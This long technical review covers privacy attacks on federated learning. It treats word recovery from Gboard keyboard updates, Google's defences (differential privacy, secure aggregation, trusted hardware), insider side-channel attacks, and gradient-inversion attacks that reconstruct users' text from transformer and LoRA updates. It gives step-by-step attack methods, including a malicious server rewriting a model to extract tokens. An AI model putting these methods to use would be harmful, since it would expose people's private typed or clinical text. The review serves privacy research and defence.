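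Suliman and Leith conclude that noise strong enough to stop the attack would also ruin the model. Their tests support this less well than their other conclusions, because they added noise to individual updates and did not train a model on noisy updates from many clients. Averaging cancels much of the noise. *Training Production Language Models without Memorizing User Data* (Ramaswamy, Thakkar et al., 2020) describes a Spanish Gboard model that Google trained with 20,000 phones per round. If each phone had added noise of 0.01, the average would have contained noise of about 0.00007. Google added noise of 0.000032 to the average, and the resulting model still outperformed the one it replaced.

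However, Google's phones trained with a learning rate of 0.5, 500 times the rate in the attack tests. A higher rate can produce larger changes for each word, which the same noise would hide less well. The results show that a small amount of noise is not enough by itself, but they do not measure the protection from a particular differential privacy guarantee, because the researchers did not clip the updates or match the noise to any value of $\varepsilon$.

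### How the tests compare with Google's training

Google's papers give enough detail to compare the tests with real training. *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes more than twenty later Gboard models that also have a 670-unit layer.

| Setting | Attack tests | Google's published training |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences per client | 16 to 256 | About 400 on average (2018 model) |
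| Passes over the data | 1 to 1,000 | 1 (2018 and 2023 models) |
| Batch size | All sentences, or 32 | 50 (2020 model) |
| Learning rate on the client | 0.001 | 0.5 (2020 model) |
| Clients in each round | Not applicable: one update examined alone | 100 to 500 (2018), 20,000 (2020), at least 6,500 (2023) |

The word attack is more relevant to real phones because it needed only one pass. The sentence results are harder to interpret because many relied on 50 to 1,000 passes, and a phone makes only one. But the learning rate was low, so each pass changed the model very little. A phone with 400 sentences, batches of 50 and a learning rate of 0.5 takes eight steps, and the step sizes add up to 4. The attack tests with 256 sentences in batches of 32 also took eight steps per pass, but at a learning rate of 0.001, so they would need 500 passes to reach the same total. The comparison is rough because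 a few large steps can have a different effect from many small ones, and Google's 2020 system also clipped each update. The researchers did not run the attack with Google's settings, but the number of passes alone doesn't rule out recovering sentences from a real update.

The test sentences were only four words long, which may have made them easier to reconstruct. The researchers chose that length to match the average of 4.1 words in *Federated learning for mobile keyboard prediction*. But that average comes from text that Google had logged on its servers and cut into short phrases. The text stored on phones for federated training was not cut, so its sentences were probably longer. Longer sentences give the attacker more chances to choose a wrong word, and each mistake affects later choices.

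Starting from the finished model, by contrast, probably made word recovery harder. An untrained model gives each of the 9,502 dictionary words roughly the same small probability. Over 1,000 typed words, each dictionary word's probabilities would add up to only about 0.1, so even a word typed once would have a negative gradient. Early training rounds could therefore reveal common words that would stay hidden once the model is well trained.

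Even a successful attack cannot reveal unusual names, slang or most passwords, because the model replaces any word outside its dictionary with a single "unknown" marker. The researchers describe the result as effectively redacted text, so their claim that an update allows the training text to be "fully reconstructed" is too strong. But they point out that a list of ordinary words can be sensitive, for example if someone is searching messages for particular keywords. They expect a model that works with characters instead of words to be much harder to attack.

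The researchers simulated the updates rather than intercepting any user's traffic, which is the most important difference from real use. They showed that a server could have read many of a user's words if it had kept that user's individual update, but not that Google kept or examined such updates.

*A Study of Privacy Preservation in Machine Learning Systems* (Suliman, 2026), a doctoral thesis that includes this research, reports a test of whether combining clients' updates makes them less revealing. Simulated clients each trained on 64 sentences from the question-and-answer network Stack Exchange, and the attack used only their combined update. Adding more clients made word recovery worse when the model had no output bias, but appeared to give no extra protection when it had one.

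This result fits the sign rule, because if nobody typed a word, its bias falls in every client's update and therefore in the total. But a rising bias in a combined update shows only that someone typed the word. If 6,500 phones each contribute a few hundred sentences, users will probably have typed almost every word in a 9,502-word dictionary, so the list of recovered words would reveal little about any one person.

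### Linking the words to a person

A list of words does more harm if the attacker knows who typed them. Suliman and Leith argue that Google could find out, because most diagnostic data that Android phones send to Google includes an identifier, the Android ID. Other data from the phone links this identifier to the phone's serial number, its SIM slot and the user's Google account. The account is often linked to a phone number, and to bank or card details if the user has bought something through Google.

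The later traffic measurements support part of this argument. The researchers found the Android ID in Gboard's diagnostic reports, along with the name of the training session. When they ran their own training server and called a session "fake phase id", that name appeared in the report to Google. But they did not show that the update itself carried the Android ID. To identify who typed the recovered words, someone at Google would have to keep an individual update and match it to the right report.

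Suliman presented the attack in a poster at Google's 2022 Workshop on Federated Learning and Analytics, but the thesis chapters on Gboard do not record a reply from the company. Google Research's *Advances in private training for production on-device language models* describes the company's protections in general terms. They include secure aggregation, which Xu and colleagues report Google used for two of the newer models. Google's researchers had acknowledged the underlying problem four years before the attack, in *Federated learning for mobile keyboard prediction*. They wrote that users had to trust the server not to "scrutinize individual weight uploads", and that they were exploring ways to reduce the need for that trust.

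## How Google changed what its servers receive from Gboard

The word-recovery attack on Gboard requires a readable update from a single phone, and Google's servers received such updates for several years. Google later used secure aggregation to hide individual updates for some models. In September 2026, it described a system in which phones no longer send updates.

### What protected updates from 2017 to 2022

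Google began testing federated learning in Gboard in April 2017 and published a paper on secure aggregation at about the same time, but Google's later accounts suggest that phones did not yet use secure aggregation. In their 2024 review, Daly and colleagues list only immediate aggregation for 2017 to 2020 and place cryptographic aggregation in 2021 to 2024. VentureBeat's *Following Apple, Google tests differential privacy in Gboard for Android* (2017) called secure aggregation the underlying privacy system, which could have led readers to think that phones already used it.

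Without cryptographic protection, Google relied on internal rules. According to *Private Federated Learning in Gboard*, a team separate from Gboard ran the training service, which gave nobody access to individual updates. Google enforced this with access controls, code review and a requirement that more than one person authorise certain actions. Before aggregation, the service also discarded each phone's network address and the token proving the device was genuine. These measures made snooping harder, but each update was still briefly readable in the server's memory.

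### Differential privacy for the language models

Google added differential privacy to the language models before it added secure aggregation. *Federated Learning with Formal Differential Privacy Guarantees* (McMahan and Thakurta, 2022) announced the change in February 2022. The first model to get a formal guarantee was the next-word predictor for Spanish users.

The training algorithm is DP-FTRL (differentially private follow-the-regularised-leader). Each phone trains on its own text and, if its update is longer than a limit $C$, scales the update down to that length. The server sums the updates from at least 6,500 phones and adds random noise to the running total from which it calculates each new model. In the models that Xu and colleagues describe, the noise has a standard deviation of $7C$ in every parameter, far more than any one phone can contribute. The noise distorts the sum much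 less, because thousands of phones tend to change the parameters for common words in the same direction.

Earlier methods gave strong privacy guarantees only if the server picked phones at random, which is difficult when phones are available only while charging on wi-fi. DP-FTRL instead limits how often each phone takes part. A timer on the phone enforces the limit, for example by making the phone wait 144 hours before taking part again.

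Google states most of its guarantees as a number $\rho$, from a variant called zero-concentrated differential privacy. Lower is stronger. Releasing one sum with Gaussian noise of standard deviation $zC$ costs $\rho = 1/(2z^2)$, so doubling the noise cuts the cost to a quarter. Costs accumulate when the same person's data contributes to more releases. A guarantee of $\rho$ implies $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-DP with

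$$\varepsilon = \rho + 2\sqrt{\rho \ln(1/\delta)}.$$

The 2022 Spanish model had $\rho = 0.81$, which this formula converts to an $\varepsilon$ of about 9.4 when $\delta$ is $10^{-10}$. Xu and colleagues use a slightly tighter conversion, under which a model with $\rho = 0.89$ has an $\varepsilon$ of 9.01. Both limits are loose, since an $\varepsilon$ of 9 allows one person's data to make some result about 8,000 times more likely. This is a worst case, and tests with planted sentences measure memorisation more directly. Xu and colleagues also note that their budgets are stricter than the US Census Bureau's, which has a $\rho$ above 2.6.

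By mid-2023, every neural network that predicted the next word in Gboard had a formal differential privacy guarantee, and Google required one for all new Gboard language models. By October 2024, Daly and colleagues had counted more than thirty such models, with $\varepsilon$ between 0.994 and 13.69.

None of this prevents a server from reading an update. The phone clips its update but adds no noise, because the server adds the noise after summing. Clipping multiplies the whole update by one positive number, which preserves the signs that the word-recovery attack uses. *Private Federated Learning in Gboard* explains that Google prioritized this form of differential privacy for models trained on sensitive text because a model on millions of phones is easier to attack than a closely guarded server. That priority makes sense only if the main concern is outsiders rather than Google.

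### Which models used secure aggregation

Suliman and Leith wrote in 2022 that Gboard did not use secure aggregation and that they knew of no real-world deployment of it. Google's documents support the first claim for Gboard's language models, but Google had already deployed secure aggregation elsewhere in Android. Hartmann reported in November 2021, in *Predicting Text Selections with Federated Learning*, that Google used it to train Smart Text Selection, which expands a tap to cover a whole address or phone number.

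Google launched secure aggregation in Gboard for a model with about 1,000 parameters that helps decide when to correct individual key presses in English. The launch came no later than June 2023, but Google gives no exact date. In June 2023, Google also launched its first language model to combine secure aggregation with DP-FTRL, which predicts the next word in US English. Xu and colleagues describe a second such model, for Spanish in Spain.

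| Date | Model | Secure aggregation | Reported $\rho$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | Smart Text Selection (Android, not Gboard) | Yes | None |
| February 2022 | Gboard next word, Spanish | No | 0.81 |
| By June 2023 | Gboard key-by-key correction, English | Yes | None |
| June 2023 | Gboard next word, US English | Yes | 0.25 |
| 2023 | Gboard next word, Spanish (Spain) | Yes | 0.52 |
| 2023 | 18 other Gboard language models | No | 0.32 to 1.86 |

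In 2023, only two of the twenty language models that Xu and colleagues analyse used secure aggregation, which they found notably slower. Google said it wanted to extend the combination of secure aggregation and differential privacy to more Gboard models that year. The 2024 review confirms that Gboard language models used it, but doesn't list which ones. For a particular model trained after mid-2023, it is often unclear from the published record whether the server could read individual updates.

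The US English model's privacy budget fell from 1.31 to 0.25 when Google added secure aggregation. Secure aggregation did not cause the drop, because it hides updates without adding noise. The newer model trained for 1,360 rounds instead of 2,800, and each phone took part at most twice, compared with up to seven times before. For Spanish, the version with secure aggregation had a weaker privacy guarantee, with a budget of 0.52 compared with 0.35 for the version without it.

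Google's documents also conflict on whether phones added noise to their updates for the US English model. The white paper says that Google combined DP-FTRL with "SecAgg/DDP". DDP is distributed differential privacy, in which each phone adds a little noise before secure aggregation hides its update. Xu and colleagues say that their work uses central rather than distributed differential privacy. If they are right, the server obtained the sum of several thousand phones' updates without protective noise.

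Phones did add noise for Smart Text Selection, as *Distributed differential privacy for federated learning* (Hartmann and Kairouz, 2023) describes. The resulting $\varepsilon$ was in the hundreds, which is too high for a meaningful formal guarantee, according to Daly and colleagues. But in Google's tests, the noise reduced memorisation by more than half.

Hartmann and Kairouz concede that a malicious server could defeat these protections by manipulating the exchange of encryption keys or by adding fake phones that leave out the noise. Suliman and Leith had made much the same objection, that users still have to trust Google if it runs both the training server and the system that verifies phones' keys.

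### How the 2026 system works

Google first used trusted hardware in Gboard for a simpler task, finding new words that people have started to type. Sun and Sun (2024) mention secure hardware for this purpose in *Improving Gboard language models via private federated analytics*. InfoQ (2025) reports that Google had deployed the approach, called confidential federated analytics, across more than 900 languages. This approach replaced a method in which each phone added enough noise to protect its own contribution.

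Daly, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Toward provably private learning from federated data*, extend the approach to training models. Google announced the system on October 2, 2026, in a blog post with the same title as the paper, Google Research's *Toward provably private learning from federated data*. Training now works as follows:

1. The phone prepares its training examples and fetches a public encryption key from a key management service, which runs in a group of TEEs.
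2. The phone checks a public log for two entries. One identifies the key service's software. The other is an access policy, which contains the full training program and digital fingerprints of the software allowed to run it.
3. The phone encrypts the examples, ties them to that policy and uploads them. It calculates no gradient and does not need to be online during training.
4. Once enough uploads have arrived, Google starts the program in a TEE. The key service checks the hardware's proof of which code is running and releases the decryption keys only if that code matches the policy. The main TEE checks other TEEs in a similar way before giving them any work.
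5. The program decrypts the examples inside the TEEs, trains on them with differential privacy, and releases new versions of the model to Google.

The system also has to recover from crashes without weakening the guarantee. If Google could repeat a training round, it would get a second copy of the result with fresh noise. Averaging the two would cancel some of the noise, and enough repeats would remove most of it. The key service therefore records which results have already left the TEE. Suppose a program releases a model every ten rounds and crashes during round 206. It can restart from the encrypted progress saved after any of rounds 200 to 205, but not from an earlier point, because it would then release the round 200 model again.

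The system guarantees that only the published program can read the data, but the program has to provide the differential privacy. Its developer is responsible for ensuring that every released result is anonymous. In the paper's sample policy, the program calculates its own privacy loss and stops with an error if $\rho$ would exceed 0.58. The phone confirms that the policy is in the public log, but does not check whether the program is safe. A badly written program could therefore be accepted, so someone outside Google has to read the log and object.

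Outsiders can't see everything, because Google can load settings into the program while it runs and can keep the code that processes each user's data secret. But auditors can see how the public program uses these inputs and work out whether the guarantee still holds. They can check far more than they could under the old system, when device owners could, with considerable effort, inspect the software on their phones but couldn't confirm that Google's server added the promised noise.

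### Gains in privacy and accuracy

In the old system, a phone had to be available when the server put together a round and stay available until the round finished. While Google trained a Japanese model over 38 days, 35.5 million phones met the conditions at some point, but only 8.5 million contributed. Another 20.5 million never received any work, and 6.5 million received some but never completed it. With the new system, Google collected 17.8 million uploads in about six days and used all of them.

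Having the uploads in advance also lets the program spread their use evenly, which provides most of the privacy gain. One English model trained for 5,000 rounds with 6,500 uploads per round, or 32.5 million uses. Google had 11.8 million uploads, so it didn't need to use any of them more than three times and could leave at least 1,822 rounds between uses of the same upload. At the same point in the old system, a phone could have taken part eight times, with gaps as short as 561 rounds.

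Fewer and more widely spaced uses reduce the noise needed for the same guarantee. To reach a $\rho$ of 0.232, the new system needed noise of 5.16 times the clipping limit, while the old system would have needed 9.54 times. Because $\rho$ is inversely proportional to the square of the noise, the old system would have had a $\rho$ of about 0.79 with the same noise as the new one.

Google then tested English models on Gboard users, with 3.5 million phones in each group. The best new model had a $\rho$ of 0.215. The model already in use had a $\rho$ of 0.641 when Google recalculated it for the same noise method. By the simple formula above, $\varepsilon$ falls from about 8.3 to 4.7 at a $\delta$ of $10^{-10}$. Training took three weeks instead of two months.

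Google cut the privacy budget to a third without making the keyboard noticeably worse in the live test. It reports neutral results for typing speed and for how often people changed words. These results do not show the better accuracy also claimed in the paper's abstract. Google tried only one training configuration per model, so further tuning might improve accuracy.

### From inverting updates to protecting raw text

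When models are trained this way, the server operator no longer has any obvious gradients to invert. Individual gradients exist only inside the TEEs, and Google receives models with noise already added. An employee who copied everything in storage would get encrypted text but not the keys to decrypt it.

However, the text itself now leaves the phone. Anyone who breaks the TEEs or the key service can read people's training examples directly, without the uncertainty of reconstructing them from an update. Depending on how the phone prepares the examples, they might also see names and unusual words that the keyboard's dictionary would have hidden from the word-recovery attack.

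A successful break could also affect many people at once, because the new system stores millions of encrypted uploads while it waits for training to start and finish. Google's 2019 system held individual updates in memory only until it had added them up. The new system's decryption keys expire, after 30 days in the paper's example, but the key service enforces the expiry only on a best-effort basis.

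This is a large departure from the original idea of federated learning. In 2019, Google researchers proposed a definition under which raw data stays on the client. In their 2024 review, Daly and colleagues proposed a new definition that drops this condition and instead requires that clients control which programs may use their data and how well those programs anonymise it. They argue that the privacy a system provides matters more than where the computation happens. That is reasonable, but someone who hears that Gboard uses federated learning may still assume that their text never leaves the phone.

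Google's new design is fairly close to sending the company raw data, the alternative that Suliman, Leith and Halimi had raised. But users no longer have to rely only on Google's word. They rely on AMD and Intel to build hardware that isolates the program, on the key service to follow its rules, and on outsiders to read the published code.

Google's own researchers are most open in their doubts about the hardware. In *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation*, Gascón and Raykova (2026) note that researchers regularly find ways to extract information from TEEs, and expect them to find more. They recommend several layers of protection so that a hardware failure alone does not expose the data. Their system runs a form of secure aggregation inside the TEE, so that even the protected program never has access to an individual's unencrypted data. Google is using it to measure how well Android's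 safety features work. This approach would be hard to apply to the new Gboard system, because its program has to read each person's text to calculate a gradient.

### Google's side-channel study

In March 2026, Google employees published *Hardening Confidential Federated Compute against Side-channel Attacks* (Bell-Clark, Cheu and colleagues, 2026), a study of how an insider might get around these hardware protections through side channels. A side channel leaks information through how a computer behaves, such as the length of its messages or the amount of memory it uses. The paper covers queries that group contributions and add them up, for example to count how many people use each app on each operating system.

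To answer such a query, several TEEs each build a table from some of the users' data, encrypt it, and send it to a main TEE, which combines the tables and adds noise. The individual tables contain no noise. Encryption hides their contents but not their length, which grows with each new row.

Suppose an insider fills one TEE with fake users who each report using one of five apps on Android: Reddit, Instagram, X, TikTok or YouTube. A real user then adds one contribution. The message is 190 bytes long if that contribution is Reddit on Android, which already has a row in the table, and 217 bytes if it is Reddit on iOS, which needs a new row. Someone watching the network can tell the two cases apart without decrypting anything.

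For the attack to work, the insider must get fake users into the system, know or arrange that the target's data goes to the same TEE, and watch the traffic between machines. Each attempt reveals little, in this case whether the person's entry was already in the table. The two lengths come from a software test of an early version, and the researchers describe the insider as hypothetical. But an insider with these abilities could learn something about one person that differential privacy was supposed to hide.

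The other attack monitors memory activity. A program usually reserves memory for a growing table in sudden steps. An insider could add fake entries until the table is just below the next step, then watch whether the target's contribution triggers it. The insider would need remote access to the machine that hosts the TEE, but not control over the TEE itself. In the researchers' test with a standard C++ table, one new entry caused a visible jump in memory activity.

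Google has implemented a defence only against the message-length attack. Its software now adds a random amount of padding to each message, varied enough to give the length its own differential privacy guarantee. The relative overhead halves each time the number of groups doubles. For the memory attack, Bell-Clark and colleagues propose growing the table at slightly random times and prove that this would limit the leak, but they do not report deploying it.

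They leave other side channels to future research, including the timing of messages and the pattern in which a program reads its memory. One problem is specific to AMD's technology, which encrypts unchanged data the same way each time. An attacker with full control of the host machine can therefore see when a value in memory changes, even without knowing what it is.

The study tested analytics queries, not model training, so it doesn't show that anyone could recover Gboard text from the new training system. A model update is usually the same size whatever the person typed, so message length should reveal less in training. Timing and memory use could still depend on the text, and the training system uses the same general kind of hardware as the analytics system. In their 2026 paper, Daly and colleagues acknowledge that current TEEs have known security limitations, but they don't measure how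 much their own system leaks in these ways.

### Apple's and Meta's designs

Apple's 2021 design keeps training on the phone, and Apple's server briefly handles each update in readable form, with noise already added. The 2024 review by Daly and colleagues also cites work from Apple on splitting aggregation between separate servers, which protects individual updates as long as the servers do not collude.

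Meta's system, Papaya, also trains on the phone but combines the results in a TEE. According to the 2026 paper by Daly and colleagues, phones work independently and upload their updates when they finish, and a server adds the updates together inside Intel hardware. If that hardware's protection failed, an attacker would get individual updates and would still have to reconstruct the data from them, whereas with Google's new system the attacker would get the training examples themselves. Meta's approach limits the size of the model because each phone has to do the training. With Google's system, phones only have to encrypt and upload their examples, though Google has so far used it only for models of up to 10 million parameters.

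## Recovering text when a server sees one client's language-model update

The attack on Gboard relied on a bias that the keyboard model keeps for each dictionary word. Larger language models are mostly transformers, which turn each word into a long vector and pass it through a stack of layers. Organisations usually fine-tune an existing model, training it a little further on their own text, and often freeze the parameters that belong to individual words. For years, attackers could recover little more than short fragments from updates to the other parameters. A 2024 method recovers whole batches of text exactly, as long as the batch doesn't contain too many words.

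### Why text resisted the search

The original gradient inversion search adjusts its fake data in small steps, which suits images because a pixel slightly too dark still looks about right. Text consists of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and there is nothing halfway between "cat" and "dog". The search usually ends at vectors that match no token, so the attacker has to round each one to the nearest token, and a single wrong choice can change the meaning. The attacker also can't try every possible text, because GPT-2's vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens allows roughly $10^{47}$ different ten-token messages.

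The first text attacks tried to work around this. TAG (2021) still searched for an input whose gradients matched the client's, but measured the mismatch differently. LAMP (2022) alternated that search with a step that revised the word sequence, preferring versions that a language model found more likely. FILM (2022) identified the client's tokens from the gradients of the word vectors, then used a language model to put them in order. *FEDSPY-LLM* (Meerza, Wang and Liu, 2026) argues that federated fine-tuning typically freezes those vectors, which rules FILM out. *DAGER* (Petrov, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2024) tested TAG and LAMP using ROUGE-1, which measures overlap in single words, and ROUGE-2, which measures overlap in pairs of neighbouring words, both out of 100. When the update came from one short sentence and the model was BERT, LAMP scored 89.6 on ROUGE-1 but 51.9 on ROUGE-2. With eight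 film reviews and GPT-2, its ROUGE-1 score was 6.8.

### The span check

Petrov and colleagues used the discreteness of text to the attacker's advantage. Because a vocabulary is finite, an attacker who can test tokens individually can test the whole vocabulary.

A transformer represents each token as a vector of $d$ numbers, where $d$ is the model's hidden dimension. It is 768 for the basic GPT-2 and 4,096 for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. Stack the vectors of the client's $b$ tokens as the rows of a matrix $Z$. The first attention layer, where tokens begin to influence one another, multiplies $Z$ by several weight matrices. One of them, the query matrix $W$, gives $Q = ZW$. By the chain rule,

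$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial W} = Z^{\top}\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial Q}.$$

This is the same rule that exposed the input of a single linear unit, written for many tokens at once. Each column of the gradient is a sum of the client's token vectors, with each vector multiplied by an error signal. The attacker knows neither the tokens nor the error signals. But every column must lie in the span of the token vectors, which is the set of all vectors that scaling and adding them can produce. If $b < d$ and the matrix of error signals has full rank, the columns span exactly that space. The attacker can therefore take the vector $v$ of any vocabulary entry and measure its distance from the space:

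$$\text{dist}(v) = \lVert v - \text{proj}(v) \rVert$$

Here $\text{proj}(v)$ is the closest point to $v$ inside the space. A token passes if the distance is zero, give or take rounding error.

Suppose that $d$ is 3 and the client's text is "pain eased", with the vectors (1, 0, 1) for "pain" and (0, 1, 1) for "eased". Let the error signals be (1, 2, 1) for "pain" and (1, −1, 2) for "eased". The gradient then has these columns:

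- pain + eased = (1, 1, 2)
- 2 × pain − eased = (2, −1, 1)
- pain + 2 × eased = (1, 2, 3)

The attacker sees only the three results. In each of them, the third number is the sum of the first two, and all the vectors with that property form a plane. So the attacker checks which vocabulary entries lie in the plane:

| Token | Vector | Is the third number the sum of the others? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
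| pain | (1, 0, 1) | Yes | Correct hit |
| eased | (0, 1, 1) | Yes | Correct hit |
| fever | (1, 1, 0) | No, the distance is 1.15 | Correct rejection |
| rash | (2, 1, 3) | Yes | False positive |

"Rash" passes the check because its vector happens to equal twice "pain" plus "eased". Petrov and colleagues prove that a random vector has zero probability of lying in the space, but real token vectors are not random, and computers round numbers. In one of their tests, GPT-2 processed 32 sequences with 391 tokens in total. The check cut the candidates for the opening tokens from about 50,000 to fewer than 300, when the correct number was 32.

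Now suppose the client had also typed "fever". Its vector points out of the plane, so the three tokens' vectors span all of three-dimensional space. Every entry in the vocabulary then passes the test, so the attacker learns nothing. The method works only when the number of tokens behind the update is smaller than the hidden dimension. *Stealing Exact Training Data from Other Clients During Federated Learning* (Shrikanth, Dambalkar and colleagues, 2026) describes a way past this limit that works on combined updates.

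### From tokens to sentences

The attacker repeats the check at the second attention layer to remove false positives and put the tokens in order. In a decoder, the type of transformer that generates text, the vector at each position depends only on that token and the ones before it. The attacker can therefore start with a possible first token, add each candidate for the second, keep the pairs whose vectors pass, and extend them the same way. For eight sentences of ten tokens each, with eight candidates per position, this takes fewer than 600 checks.

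Encoders such as BERT are harder to attack, because every vector depends on the whole sentence. The attacker has to test complete sentences, and there are about a billion candidates in the same example. Petrov and colleagues stopped their search at 10 million. On film reviews, their ROUGE-1 score for BERT fell from 100 with one review to 37.1 with eight.

For decoders, the results follow the hidden dimension closely. These are the ROUGE-1 scores on film reviews:

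| Reviews in the batch | GPT-2 ($d$ = 768) | Llama 2 7B ($d$ = 4,096) |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| 32 | 98.0 | 100.0 |
| 64 | 2.8 | 97.9 |
| 128 | 0.0 | 99.7 |

Larger models therefore leak more under this attack. At 20 tokens per message, the limit is about 38 messages for GPT-2 and 204 for Llama 2. Long documents reach the limit sooner. The attack recovered a single 512-token legal text perfectly from a GPT-2 update, but two such texts would exceed GPT-2's limit, and eight would reach even Llama 2's.

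The attack can also work when a client takes several local training steps. Petrov and colleagues had a client train GPT-2 on 16 reviews in batches of four, going through them ten times, for 40 steps in total. The attack still scored 95.4. If training barely changes the token vectors, each step's gradient at the first attention layer is a mixture of the same vectors, and so is the sum of the gradients. With a learning rate five times as high, the score dropped to 84.2. All the text a client uses in the round counts towards the limit, so a client with hundreds of documents would be well beyond it even if each batch were small.

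### Longer texts and other architectures

The attack by Meerza and colleagues, published in April 2026, returns to searching, with the span as a guide. It adjusts fake token vectors to match the client's gradient and adds a penalty that grows with their distance from the span. To order the tokens, it tries each remaining one in the next position and keeps the one whose gradient is closest in direction to the client's. For four short sentences on Llama 2, this ordering step raised ROUGE-2 from 23.5 to 93.1.

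The researchers attacked GPT-2, BERT, T5 and several Llama models with batches of up to 128 texts. The texts were single sentences (context length 32 tokens), film reviews (128 tokens) and clinical notes from the MIMIC-III hospital database (256 tokens). The gains were clearest on encoders. On BERT, with a batch of eight clinical notes, their attack had a ROUGE-1 score of 50.9, compared with 22.4 for the 2024 attack. From a batch of four, they recovered nearly every word of a note about a newborn admitted to intensive care, although the word "sepsis" was recovered in fragments.

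On decoders, Petrov and colleagues' older attack is often still better than Meerza and colleagues' newer one when the older attack's condition holds. With 64 short sentences and Llama 2, the older attack scored 99.9 and the newer one 51.7. The GPT-2 comparison is unclear. The main results give the newer attack 63.6 for 32 sentences and 47.7 for 64, and the older one 91.2 and 86.3. But the appendix lists 91.2 and 86.3 as the newer attack's scores, so one set is probably a mistake.

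With batches of 128, the new attack scored between 8 and 33, depending on the model and data. Scores this low are weak evidence of a leak because common words can match by chance. *TIGER*, a June 2026 paper that also builds on the span check, reports that the old LAMP attack scored 9.8 on one sequence and 23.3 on sixteen. Sixteen sequences are harder to recover than one, so the higher score probably comes from guessing frequent words.

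### Fine-tuning with LoRA

Many organisations fine-tune with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the model and trains only small added matrices. For a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix, it adds two thin matrices whose product has the same shape. Their shared inner dimension is the rank, $r$. At rank 8, the client trains and sends updates for only about 65,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million.

This removes much of the information the span check needs. The gradient of the first thin matrix has $r$ columns, so the attacker sees only $r$ mixtures of the token vectors. In the three-dimensional example, rank 1 might leave just the first column, (1, 1, 2), which defines a line that contains neither "pain" nor "eased". The check therefore rejects the correct words when a client has too many tokens for the rank, whereas it accepts every word when there are too many for the hidden dimension.

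Petrov and colleagues scored about 95 on Llama 2 with LoRA, but at rank 256. *MineGrad* (Sami, Sen and Güler, 2026) puts the typical range at 1 to 64 and reports that the 2024 attack did much worse when the rank was below 16, the number of tokens in each test sentence. At rank 32, with four short sentences, Meerza and colleagues reached ROUGE-1 scores of 72.5 on BERT, 61.9 on GPT-2 and 55.7 on Llama 2, compared with more than 90 on each model without LoRA. When the client trained small added layers, known as adapters, the scores were between 41 and 50. LoRA and adapters therefore give some unintended protection, but an honest-but-curious server can still recover around half of the words in a small batch.

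Sami and colleagues get around the rank limit, but only by giving the server much more power. Their server is malicious: it rewrites the pre-trained model before clients download it, and sets the starting values of the LoRA matrices. The attack, published in August 2026, works as follows:

1. The server adds a marker to the token vector at each position in the sentence. The marker puts about 100 and −100 in a pair of places that differs for every position.
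2. It rewrites the model's layers so that they pass the vectors along almost unchanged.
3. It sets the LoRA matrices so that each column of the gradient targets one position. The column is still a sum of all the token vectors, but each vector's weight is the product of its two numbers in the target's pair of places.
4. For the target, that product is about 10,000 in size. For other tokens, whose numbers there usually lie between −1 and 1, it is at most about 1. The column is therefore almost exactly a multiple of the target's vector.
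5. The server divides by a known factor, subtracts the marker and looks up the word.

The server can read as many tokens from each layer as the rank, so at rank 4 it needs four layers to read 16 tokens. The researchers tested single 16-token texts from five collections of news, encyclopaedia entries, reviews and questions. On RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, they recovered practically everything. They recovered 98% to nearly 100% of tokens from batches of eight texts and 42% to 52% from batches of 64. When the texts were 32 tokens long, the server could still target only 16 tokens with four layers, and the researchers recovered about 80% of those 16.

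The rewritten model is useless for its supposed task. Sami and colleagues accept this because the attack needs only one round and clients rarely watch training. The assumption that nobody is watching is plausible for phones that train overnight, but a hospital that tested the downloaded model before fine-tuning it would probably notice the problem straight away.

### Noise, rounding and clipping

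The 2024 check is a pass-or-fail test with a strict threshold, so small errors in the gradient can make it reject the right tokens. The attack in *TIGER* has no such threshold. It adjusts each token vector to bring it as close as possible to the spans at the first 15 layers, and only then looks up the nearest token. The researchers attacked Gemma 3 4B, a decoder from Google, using 16-token passages from Wikipedia. They added random noise to every number in the gradient and obtained these ROUGE-1 scores:

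| Passages in the batch | No noise | Noise of 0.00001 | Noise of 0.0001 | Noise of 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.8 | 97.4 | 94.1 | 71.1 |
| 2 | 98.9 | 89.8 | 49.6 | 38.1 |
| 4 | 99.1 | 92.9 | 42.2 | 27.8 |
| 8 | 92.2 | 83.9 | 27.8 | 19.4 |

The 2024 attack scored zero at every noise level. It also scored zero when the researchers stored the gradients in a common 16-bit format, while the new attack's score fell only from 99.1 to 94.5. Petrov and colleagues had reported scores above 99 with 16-bit Llama models, so the effect of rounding may depend on the model, what gets rounded and the choice of threshold.

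On EmbeddingGemma 300M, an encoder, the new attack scored 60.3 without noise on 16 passages of 16 tokens each. On a single 256-token passage, it scored 64.5 for words but only 26.5 on ROUGE-L, which depends on word order. Noise of 0.00001 cut the score for one short passage from 90.8 to 48.1. The attacker must also know the number of passages and the length of each.

*TIGER* overstates the decoder results by presenting them as the first successful reconstructions against differential privacy. The researchers added noise but did not clip the gradients or calculate a privacy guarantee. They also tested the attack only up to a noise level of 0.001, although fine-tuning accuracy hardly suffered until the noise exceeded 0.01. An operator could apparently add ten times as much noise as the highest level tested, with little loss of accuracy. The experiment does show that very light noise is not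 a safe defence for a client with a single short text.

Meerza and colleagues tested noise and clipping using BERT and four film reviews. The recovered text had a ROUGE-1 score of about 77 without a defence, 71.5 with noise of 0.00001, 62.9 with clipping at 0.3, and 59.1 with both. They describe the combination as differential privacy too. If 0.3 is the maximum length of an update, the formula behind Google's guarantees gives a privacy loss $\rho$ of about 450 million for a single release. The Gboard models had values below 2. Meerza and colleagues avoided stronger noise because it badly reduced the model's accuracy, but, as with the Gboard tests, averaging over many clients would cancel much of the noise.

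The drop in scores with clipping is harder to interpret. Scaling the whole update down, as Gboard's phones do, leaves every column in the same span, so it shouldn't defeat a span check on its own. Probably either the researchers capped individual numbers instead, or the attacks' settings did not suit smaller gradients.

Clipping at 1 completely stopped the attack by Sami and colleagues, but noise with a standard deviation of 1 did not, because the server had inflated the numbers it reads to recover the text. Clipping limits that inflation, which is why differential privacy needs both clipping and noise. Clipping alone may protect less than this test suggests. If the client scales down its whole update, each column still points towards the right word, so the server could look up the word by direction. Sami and colleagues already look up words this way when the client uses Adam, a training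 method that rescales gradients.

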